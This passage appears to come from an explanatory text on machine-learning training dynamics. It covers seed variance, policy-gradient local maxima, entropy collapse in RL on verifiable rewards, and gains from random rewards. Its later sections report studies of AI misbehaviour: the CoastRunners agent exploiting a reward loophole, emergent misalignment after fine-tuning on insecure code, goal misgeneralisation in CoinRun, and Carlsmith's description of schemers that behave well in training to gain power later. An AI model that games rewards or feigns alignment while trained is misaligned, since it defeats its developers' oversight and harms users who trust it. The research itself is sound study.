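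Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used 80 seeds per setting. Pretraining a large model 80 times is too expensive, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models and retrained them on news text mixed with data from the multiple-choice test MMLU, which made up 10% of the total. The models with 0.5 billion weights fell into two clusters. One cluster scored near 0% because its models didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least about 25%, the level of guessing. All 80 models with 1.5 billion weights scored around or above that level, but with less MMLU data, models of this size also split into two clusters.

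Their experiment on grammar had the opposite result. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two different rules. For "The dog that can swim does bark", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, "does", to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first one, "can". Most three-layer models applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different questions. Six-layer models were more consistent, but the seed determined which rule they followed. Most followed the correct rule and scored 100%, while some followed the simpler one and scored 0%.

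Larger models can also vary more between fine-tuning runs. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Part of this variation comes from the limited number of test examples. Excluding that part, Jordan estimates standard deviations of 0.21 and 2.08 points, so the larger model varied about ten times as much.

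More training data doesn't reliably reduce the spread between seeds either. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) examines how compressing speech models affects their fairness to different groups of speakers. The variation due to the seed grew when the training speech increased from 100 to 460 hours. At 460 hours, the seed caused more variation than the compression in 23 of 30 comparisons, but at 960 hours it did so in only 6.

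These results suggest that scale helps most when a model either learns a skill or fails to, and learning it clearly improves the model's fit to the data. If two rules fit the data equally well, a larger model may simply follow one of them more consistently.

### How many runs a claim needs

Thorough tests of one model can support a claim about that model, but a claim about a training method requires several runs with different seeds, because a single result may reflect the seed. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), raising the number of training examples from 2,000 to 2,600 seemed to cut the error rate from 4.9% to 3.5% with seed 42. With three new seeds, the average error was about 4% at every training set size. One step of the apparent improvement had been statistically significant, but the test accounted only for the choice of test examples, so it couldn't show whether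 another seed would give the same result.

The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose results vary across seeds with a standard deviation σ, and we want a 90% chance of detecting a true difference d between two methods at the usual 5% significance level. Each method then needs about

n ≈ 21·(σ/d)² runs

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. Across three seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. By the formula, detecting the paper's largest effect, 6.3 points, takes 11 runs per method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points takes 40, which matches the paper's own estimates. These numbers are rough because three runs are too few to measure σ well. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. Despite the variation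 in accuracy, all three models reasoned in Greek throughout.

Three runs can be enough to detect a very large effect. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics raised its score on a competition test from 14.7% to an average of 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 2 points across three seeds. A few runs can also establish the direction of an effect but not its exact size. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made every model tested more harmful, but one small Llama model's harmfulness score varied from 0.73 to 0.82 across five runs.

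Averages are less useful when runs fall into separate groups. If 12% of runs end in a bad group, as with BERT on MNLI, three runs have a 68% chance of missing it, and it takes 24 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Ten runs without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%. Researchers should therefore report every run's score, since the average BERT score of 28% doesn't show that some models scored near 5% and others near 55%.

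More runs are of little use if the test can't tell the solutions apart. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of test that can:

- Report accuracy separately for subgroups, such as patients with different skin types.
- Test on data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as pictures from a new camera.
- Change one thing in an input and check whether the answer changes as it should, for instance by swapping the subject and object of a sentence.

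Each of these requires someone to decide in advance which behaviour matters. HANS exposed the differences between the BERT models because its designers had guessed which shortcuts a model might learn.

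## Learning from reward: policies stuck at a local maximum

The BERT models in the seed experiment all learned from the same sentences, whatever answers they gave. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, so its behaviour determines what data it gets. If it stops trying an action too early, it learns nothing more about that action, and training can stall at a low reward even though a much better behaviour exists. Bad behaviour can also earn the highest possible reward, but that is a separate problem and needs a different solution.

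### Making rewarded actions more likely

A policy gives each possible action a a probability π(a). If r(a) is the action's reward, the average reward is J = Σₐ π(a)·r(a). Policy-gradient methods climb the gradient of J with respect to the weights:

∇J = Σₐ π(a)·r(a)·∇log π(a)

Because of the factor π(a), a system can estimate this sum simply by acting:

1. Sample an action from the policy and observe its reward.
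2. Subtract the policy's average reward. The difference is the action's advantage.
3. Change the weights to make the action more likely if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Subtracting the average leaves the expected gradient unchanged but makes the estimate less noisy. The factor π(a) also causes policies to get stuck at a local maximum, because an action that the policy rarely takes has little influence on the gradient, however good it is.

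### A narrow policy on the lower of two peaks

Suppose the action is a single number and the reward is

R(a) = exp(−a²) + 2·exp(−(a − 5)²)

The reward for an action a has a peak of height 1 near a = 0 and a peak of height 2 near a = 5, and drops below 0.006 between them. The policy draws a from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and training adjusts μ.

If σ is very small, the policy's gradient depends only on the slope of the reward at μ. At μ = 0, the higher peak contributes a slope of 20·exp(−25), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If μ moves to just 0.01, the lower peak contributes a slope of 0.02 back toward 0, which is about 70 million times as strong. So the lower peak is a true local maximum, the counterpart of the spurious minimum that trapped the six-neuron student network.

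A wider policy can escape a local maximum because it averages the reward over a larger range. With σ = 1, the average reward still has a local maximum near μ = 0. With σ = 2, that maximum disappears, and gradient ascent moves μ from 0 to about 4.8.

However, if training also adjusts σ, the policy can lose this means of escaping the local maximum. A policy centred at 0 earns 0.58 on average with σ = 1 and almost 1 with a tiny σ, so reducing σ immediately raises the average reward. The policy then stops producing the distant actions that could have revealed the higher peak.

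### A plateau that looks like a local maximum

In the next example, nothing prevents training from reaching the best action, but training still moves away from it at first. There are three actions, each with a trainable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, π(a) = exp(θₐ) / Σ exp(θ). The exact gradient for each score is π(a) times the action's advantage. The average reward here is 0.892.

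| Action | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Gradient of its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 0.108 | 0.00108 |
| Middle | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.008 | 0.00784 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.01 | −0.892 | −0.00892 |

The best action has by far the largest advantage, but the middle action is 98 times as likely, so the middle action's score rises about seven times as fast. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, the best action becomes less likely even though its score is rising.

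With a step size of 0.4, its probability falls from 1% to about 0.56% over the first 1,200 steps and reaches 50% only after about 5,000. Meanwhile, the average reward stays close to 0.9, so someone watching the reward curve might conclude that training had finished.

The turning point comes when the worst action has become rare enough. Until then, it keeps the average reward below 0.9, so the middle action looks better than average. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the condition for three actions, which in this example requires the best action to be 4.5 times as likely as the worst.

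The starting policy can greatly affect how long training takes. In one example, three actions had rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 for these actions, it was close to the optimum after 100 steps. When the first two probabilities were swapped, it took more than 7,000 steps to move away from the action worth 0.9.

### What the convergence proofs guarantee

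Agarwal and colleagues proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) that exact gradient steps on softmax scores always reach the best policy in the end, if each situation has its own separate scores. Mei and colleagues added a rate. For a single choice among several actions with rewards between 0 and 1, their argument has three parts:

1. The gradient is at least as long as the probability of the best action times the gap between its reward and the current average. It can therefore vanish only if the gap closes or the best action's probability goes to zero.
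2. That probability never falls below some positive number c during the whole run. This follows from Agarwal and colleagues' result.
3. With a step size of 0.4, each step raises the average reward by at least a fifth of the squared length of the gradient.

Together these imply that after t steps the gap is at most 5/(c²·t). In the three-action example, c is about 0.0056, so the bound doesn't fall below the starting gap of 0.108 until step 1.5 million. If all K actions start with equal probability, c is at least 1/K and the bound is much tighter.

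Training can take far longer when there are many situations that follow one another. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) cites examples where exact softmax gradients need exponential time, or worse, just to bring the gap below a fixed level. The theorem also requires training to have some chance of starting from every situation, and Mei and colleagues give a counterexample without this condition. If training never visits a situation, the gradient there is zero, and the policy never learns what to do there.

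Real systems estimate the gradient from sampled actions, which can cause some update rules to settle permanently on the wrong action. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) explains this with a committal rate. If the policy happens to sample the same poor action repeatedly, and the probability of choosing any other action shrinks like 1/tᵅ, then α is the committal rate.

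For α = 2, the chance of never trying another action from step 2 onwards is (1 − 1/4)·(1 − 1/9)·(1 − 1/16)·…, which equals 1/2. For α = 1, the chance of not trying another action up to step T is 1/T, which goes to zero as T grows, so the policy eventually tries one. The paper proves that an update rule can reach the best action with certainty only if its committal rate on the poor actions is small.

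Plain softmax gradient steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain, which gives α = 1, just enough to avoid permanent failure. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that for a single repeated choice, sampled softmax gradients reach the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. So sampling alone doesn't cause permanent failure, but it can when combined with an update that makes the policy commit too quickly.

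None of this covers neural networks, where changing the policy in one situation also changes it in others. Agarwal and colleagues' guarantees are weaker for policies that may be unable to represent the best behaviour.

### Paying for variety

A common remedy is to reward the policy for keeping its actions varied. Entropy, −Σₐ π(a)·log π(a), measures this variation. It is zero for a policy that always takes the same action, 1.10 for one that takes three actions equally often, and 0.11 for the policy in the three-action example. Mei and colleagues analyse training on the reward plus τ times the entropy.

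With τ = 0.1, the gradient at the start of that example changes to 0.0056 for the best action, −0.0012 for the middle one and −0.0044 for the worst, so the best action becomes more likely from the first step. More generally, the bonus makes the distance to the optimum shrink exponentially, whereas without it the distance can't shrink faster than 1/t.

The bonus also changes which policy is optimal. With τ = 0.1, the optimal policy takes the best action only 73% of the time and the middle one 27%. Mei and colleagues therefore consider switching the bonus off after a while or reducing it gradually.

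The same bonus would not move the narrow policy off the lower peak. If training also adjusts the policy's width, σ settles near 0.24, which is far too narrow for its sampled actions to reach a peak at a = 5. Escaping a true local maximum takes more than the modest push towards variety that is enough on a plateau. The policy's actions must vary enough to reach across the gap, or training must start on the other side of it.

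### The boat that circled for points

One well-known failure looks like a policy stuck at a local maximum but probably isn't. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are meant to finish quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

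By OpenAI's account, the agent scored more by circling than it could have by completing the course in the normal way, so finishing the race was not a higher peak that it had failed to find. DeepMind (2020) describes circling as the optimal policy under these rewards. But nobody has ruled out a higher-scoring route, so the agent may have been at a local maximum of the score. Even then, a better search would have found a better way to collect points rather than teaching the agent to race.

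We can tell the two problems apart by computing the reward that the desired behaviour would earn. If it is higher than the current policy's reward, the search has failed, and a wider policy, an entropy bonus or a different starting point may help. If it is lower, the reward is wrong, and better exploration only makes the agent more likely to find the loophole.

OpenAI's proposed fixes therefore concern the reward. They include imitating human players, asking people to judge the agent's behaviour, and learning from many similar games what a race normally requires. Demonstrations can also help a policy stuck at a local maximum, by starting further training near a higher peak. In the boat race, however, further training on the same points could lead the agent back to the lagoon, so the demonstrations would have to replace the points as the training signal.

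A reward for intermediate progress doesn't always create such a loophole. DeepMind notes that these extra rewards can change the optimal policy if they are not potential-based. A potential gives every position a value, and the agent earns the change in value as it moves. If future rewards count in full, going round a circle then earns nothing, because the boat returns to the value where it started. In CoastRunners, each lap earned three more targets. (An agent can also earn a high reward in training and pursue the wrong goal elsewhere, which is a separate problem.)

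### Language models trained on checkable answers

For a language model, each action is the choice of the next token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, the model earns its reward when the finished answer passes an automatic check. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and computes each answer's advantage as

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

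If one of eight answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. If all eight are wrong, they all get an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time produces no correct answer in 92% of groups of eight, so a rare good answer has little influence, as in the three-action example.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how quickly models lose variety (entropy) under this training. They trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics and programming. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, 94% of the fall and 93% of the gain had occurred.

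Without measures to preserve entropy, accuracy R followed the entropy H closely:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. If a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, for instance, accuracy is 31% at an entropy of 0.5 and 47% at 0.1, and can never exceed 50%. Three different algorithms produced the same curve. In the Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

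Entropy falls because the model's likely actions tend to have positive advantages. Cui and colleagues show that the change in entropy depends on the covariance between an action's log-probability and its advantage. Rewarding a likely action lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare one raises it. The covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling.

The ceiling can be raised, however. Cui and colleagues tested two methods that limit the updates for the few tokens with the highest covariance. According to *Recipe*, the documentation of the training library verl, the better method raised the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 21.8% to 36.8%, and on AIME 2025 from 16.2% to 30.8%. For the 7-billion-weight model, the average gain over all tests was only 2 percentage points.

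An ordinary entropy bonus did not work, although there are theoretical reasons to use one on small problems. It may have failed because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, most of them nonsensical at any given point, and the bonus raises the probabilities of those tokens too.

Cui and colleagues say that their formula linking entropy to accuracy may not be universal, since studies with other models or with data from outside the model found different patterns. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) warns that a policy with low entropy can still be poor, so entropy can stabilise training but can't replace a good reward signal. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the more entropy a model lost, the less its confidence matched its accuracy.

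### New abilities or more reliable old ones

If training mostly narrows a model's answers, it may only make the model better at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

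Two invented problems show why k matters:

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Judged by one attempt, training nearly tripled the score. Judged by 256 attempts, it halved the range of problems the model can solve.

Yue and colleagues found that, in mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-weight original model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In a controlled run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six algorithms gave similar results.

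A model that tries often enough can reach the right number by luck, even with wrong reasoning, so the researchers read the answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

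They also report that the original model already assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. Lost entropy explained part of the narrowing. When they sampled the trained model more randomly, to match the original's entropy, it improved slightly but still did worse than the original.

By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole curve above the original model's. This fits the view of training as a search, because a policy gradient can only strengthen solutions the model samples, while distillation supplies solutions it might never have found.

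The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and training raises the success rate of each step from 50% to 95%. The chance of completing the task rises from about one in a million to 36%. In practice, the trained model can do a task that the original could not, even though training only made it more reliable at steps it could already do. This would count as a new ability under pass@k at k = 256, because the original model would almost always fail all 256 attempts.

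The limit may also be specific to certain training methods. Cui and colleagues accept that there is a ceiling when entropy runs out, but they attribute it to the loss of entropy, not to reinforcement learning itself. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the original, and they suggest better exploration and tasks with several rounds of interaction.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that training with a curriculum can go beyond the base model. A curriculum orders the training problems, typically from easy to hard, so that practice on easier problems could help with harder ones. If this practice raises the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 10%, the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one correct answer rises from 8% to 57%.

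The evidence shows that common RLVR methods narrowed the models Yue and colleagues tested. Reinforcement learning may still be able to add abilities, and the results may not hold for models trained with far more computation.

### Gains from random rewards

Surprising evidence that training can draw out abilities a model already has comes from rewards that carry no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correctness check with increasingly poor substitutes. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

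| An answer earns a reward if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It contains a formatted final answer, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Other model families behaved differently. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse, although correct rewards did help OLMo.

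Much of the difference came from the Qwen model's tendency, learned in pretraining, to write Python code in its answers. It did this in 65% of answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. After training on random rewards, the model wrote code in up to 95.6% of its answers. If nothing else had changed, this shift would have raised accuracy to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain.

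Shao and colleagues also induced the use of Python directly, by making the untrained Qwen model begin with a sentence introducing a solution in Python. It scored 64.4%. The same opening sentence lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another run, they rewarded only answers that contained the word "python", and the Qwen model improved again.

This explains why more code helped, but a random reward doesn't favour code. The average advantage is zero whatever the answer contains. Every policy earns the same expected reward, so the reward surface is flat and any consistent direction in training must come from an implicit bias.

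Shao and colleagues trace a model's drift towards its existing behaviour to clipping, a rule that stops an update from changing a token's probability too far at once. With the usual limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the push stops. A token at 90% would have to exceed 100% to reach its upper limit, so that limit never affects it. Clipping therefore cuts short upward pushes on rare tokens more often, which favours the tokens the model already tends to choose.

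Without clipping, the consistent gain disappeared, and accuracy rose or fell depending on the seed. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* proves, in a simple setting with random rewards, that the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, so the net change in entropy depends on the values of the two limits.

Other researchers suspect contamination, meaning that the Qwen models' pretraining data included test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) attributes the surprising results to this. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the models' internals and argues that random rewards switch them from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

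By contrast, *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that none of its training sets are among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, and finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy. The test problems could still be contaminated, which is the more serious worry.

The two explanations can both be true, and Shao and colleagues' results contain hints of each. The Qwen model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which simple recall of answers can't explain. But it stopped using code when they put the same problems in a different story. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points.

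In the February 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping. The first version had left the mechanism open. They now state that these gains need not reflect any real improvement in ability. Many papers had tested new reward methods mainly on Qwen models, where almost any reward seemed to work, so *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing on several model families and including a run with random rewards as a control.

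## Language models fine-tuned on insecure code, and the dispute over which goals training favours

Random rewards changed a Qwen model mainly by strengthening a habit it had learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of example can also bring out behaviour that appears in none of the examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models to write code with security holes, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, although fitting the training data required only a change in how they wrote code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where a misaligned model is one that acts against the intentions of its developers or users. Researchers dispute a similar question about more capable systems: if an honest model and one that only pretends to be honest would earn the same reward, which does training favour?

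### Insecure code and its controls

The models had already gone through safety training. Researchers then fine-tuned them on examples in which the assistant wrote code with security vulnerabilities and didn't mention them. Afterwards, the models sometimes gave harmful replies even to a remark like "I am bored". According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

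Two control experiments produced no such effect. Fine-tuning on secure code left the models' other answers harmless, so training on code isn't enough to cause the change. Insecure code didn't cause it either when the examples presented the code as educational. The effect seems to depend on what the answers imply about the assistant, which quietly harms a trusting user in the original examples but does what the user wants in the educational ones.

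Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before publication had not expected this result. The researchers then built new data sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, which produce the effect more reliably and with more coherent answers.

The rate of misaligned answers varies widely between experiments. In one experiment, about 40% of a model's answers to general questions were misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured only 4.48% in another model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, after the same kind of training. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the data sets differed and Li and colleagues counted only coherent answers.

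GPT-4o wrote the medical data under instructions to be subtly harmful, so some trace of those instructions could in principle have caused the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, therefore also used human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public website. Fine-tuning on the most downvoted answers made models broadly misaligned, so the effect doesn't require machine-written data. The most upvoted answers also made models misaligned, but less so, which suggests that further fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the examples are good.

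### Forcing a model to learn only the narrow task

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. They first mixed bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad, and with fewer bad examples it learned neither behaviour well.

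They succeeded by adding a penalty for any change on other subjects:

loss = error on bad medical advice + λ·KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the fine-tuned model's next-word probabilities have moved from the original model's, and is zero if the two models agree completely. The researchers computed it on questions from other fields, such as finance, with both good and bad answers, so a large λ keeps the model's behaviour in those fields close to the original's.

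| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | below 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

The last row shows that a narrow solution exists and that the model can represent it. But a weaker penalty could produce a model that only seemed narrow. Such a model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but broad misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. The misalignment had been present but too weak to affect the answers.

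The researchers then compared narrow and broad solutions in three ways, using three kinds of small addition to one of the model's 48 layers. The simplest was a steering vector, which adds the same numbers to the layer's internal signal whatever the input. The other two were LoRA additions of rank 1 and rank 32.

- They multiplied each trained addition by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical data. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the broad solution's.
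- They replaced the weights x with √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y, where y is random noise at right angles to x. At every noise level ε, the loss of the narrow solution rose more.
- They removed the KL penalty from a model that had learned the narrow solution and continued training. The model became broadly misaligned.

### Why the broad change fits better

A model with two weights partly reproduces the first two findings. The weight g is the strength of a general tendency to give harmful answers, and m is the strength of a tendency limited to medicine. The harmfulness of an answer is 3g + m on medical questions and 3g on all others. The factor of 3 reflects the assumption that pretraining has made the general tendency easy to strengthen. Every training example is a medical question with a target harmfulness of 1.

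| Solution | g | m | Norm | Medical questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Narrow solution | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As in the earlier regression with two weights, gradient descent finds the exact fit with the smallest norm, which here is 90% general. The broad solution is also more stable than the narrow one. For ε = 0.1 and noise of the same length as the weights, its output on medical questions changes by 0.005, compared with about 0.3 for the narrow solution.

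The toy model doesn't reproduce the third finding. Both of its solutions fit the data perfectly, so the gradient at the narrow one is zero and further training would not change it. The real models reverted to the broad solution because their narrow solutions had a higher training loss than the broad ones, and further training could reduce it. Emergent misalignment in these experiments is therefore not a clean case of implicit bias between two equally good fits.

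This is puzzling, because a model that gives bad advice only on medical questions should fit medical data just as well as one that gives bad advice on every subject. The researchers suggest that the narrow model has to recognise medical questions and sometimes fails. Cross-entropy penalises large errors heavily, even when they are rare. Suppose the narrow model gives the expected harmful word a probability of 0.9 in 95% of cases, but 0.01 when it fails to recognise the subject. Its average loss is 0.33. A broad model that always gives the word a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, although it gives the word a lower probability in most cases. A commenter on the post objected that language models recognise medical questions easily and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The researchers had not yet tested their explanation.

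The gap in loss may also depend on how little of the model they trained. A steering vector can't distinguish medical questions from others by itself, so only the layers after it can make that distinction. The rank-32 addition is more flexible but still changes only one layer. If all the weights could change, the narrow solution might fit as well as the general one, and only then would implicit bias alone determine which one training finds.

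Changing the learning rate during training doesn't seem to prevent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the learning rate, which could move the weights into another basin. They looked for a run with clearly better behaviour on general questions at the same or a lower training loss and found none. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. They can't tell whether the runs reached the same minimum or different minima with the same misalignment.

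### Personas, forgetting and distance from the training data

The efficiency of the broad solution doesn't explain why pretraining gives a model such a convenient general tendency. A popular answer is that pretraining on text by many kinds of people teaches a model many personas, and that harmful examples strengthen a malicious one. Li and colleagues cite work in which researchers found internal features for such personas and used them to steer a model's behaviour. The persona and efficiency accounts are compatible, since an existing persona is one reason a small change to the weights could have a broad effect.

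Li and colleagues reject the persona account and argue that emergent misalignment spreads from the training data to similar prompts. They measured how far the original model's internal activations for each of 822 test prompts lay from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to receive more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set.

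That figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. In three of the four data sets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The researchers found no strong link between closeness and open-endedness for insecure code, but distance still correlated with the scores there.

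To test the persona account, they compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been instructed to be evil. On a broader set of prompts, the average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code but −0.08 with the instruction. The correlations with the instruction ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in the Olmo model the correlation was almost the same as after fine-tuning. The results are evidence against a malicious persona that takes over equally on every prompt, but a persona could also appear more strongly in contexts that resemble the training data.

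The format of the data matters too. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as code instead of advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. They also questioned a result from *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, in which Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied a simplified case in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and argued that different harmful data sets lead to nearly the same direction in a model's activations. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but the cosine between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. There may be several broad solutions, and which one a model learns depends on the data.

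*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to the erosion of earlier safety training. Erosion probably contributes, as the results with upvoted chemistry answers suggest, but the content of the new examples matters more. If erosion were the whole explanation, a misaligned model should behave like the pretrained model before safety training. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 320 questions about harmful topics. Their scores were correlated across questions, but the average correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation, and the typical scores differed in all seven models tested. Erosion also doesn't explain why secure code had no effect in the original experiment.

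### Agents that went right instead of to the coin

Reinforcement learning offers a simpler case in which several goals fit the same training. CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

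The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The reward in CoinRun was correct, unlike in the boat race, where the points themselves rewarded the wrong behaviour. The agents learned to earn the reward in training, where "go right" and "get the coin" led to the same actions.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose randomly among moves to the right got it in 55.50%, so most of the agent's successes could have been accidental. The small difference may only reflect the agent's skill at avoiding obstacles.

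Langosco and colleagues also removed the barrier at the end of the level, so the agent could pass through the wall. It did so in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The algorithm trains a second component, the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The agent's actions therefore fitted the goal "go right", while the critic's estimates fitted "reach the wall". This shows that the parts of a trained system don't all have to fit a single goal.

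When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more often on the test levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent still learned to find coins throughout the level.

Variety was less effective in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. When the region is small, an agent that heads for the corner ends up close to the cheese anyway, so it gains little by learning to look for the cheese.

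In another maze, agents were trained to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice was a mistake under the training reward, because colour and shape always went together during training. The preference shows an inductive bias towards colour, which the researchers could detect only by separating the two features.

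### Counting the goals that fit

Changing the training levels can separate "go right" from "get the coin", but it may not expose a system that behaves well in training for strategic reasons. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a system a schemer if it performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or other AI systems. Such a system would have to understand that it is in training, care about outcomes after the period over which training rewards it, and conclude that good behaviour now serves its goal.

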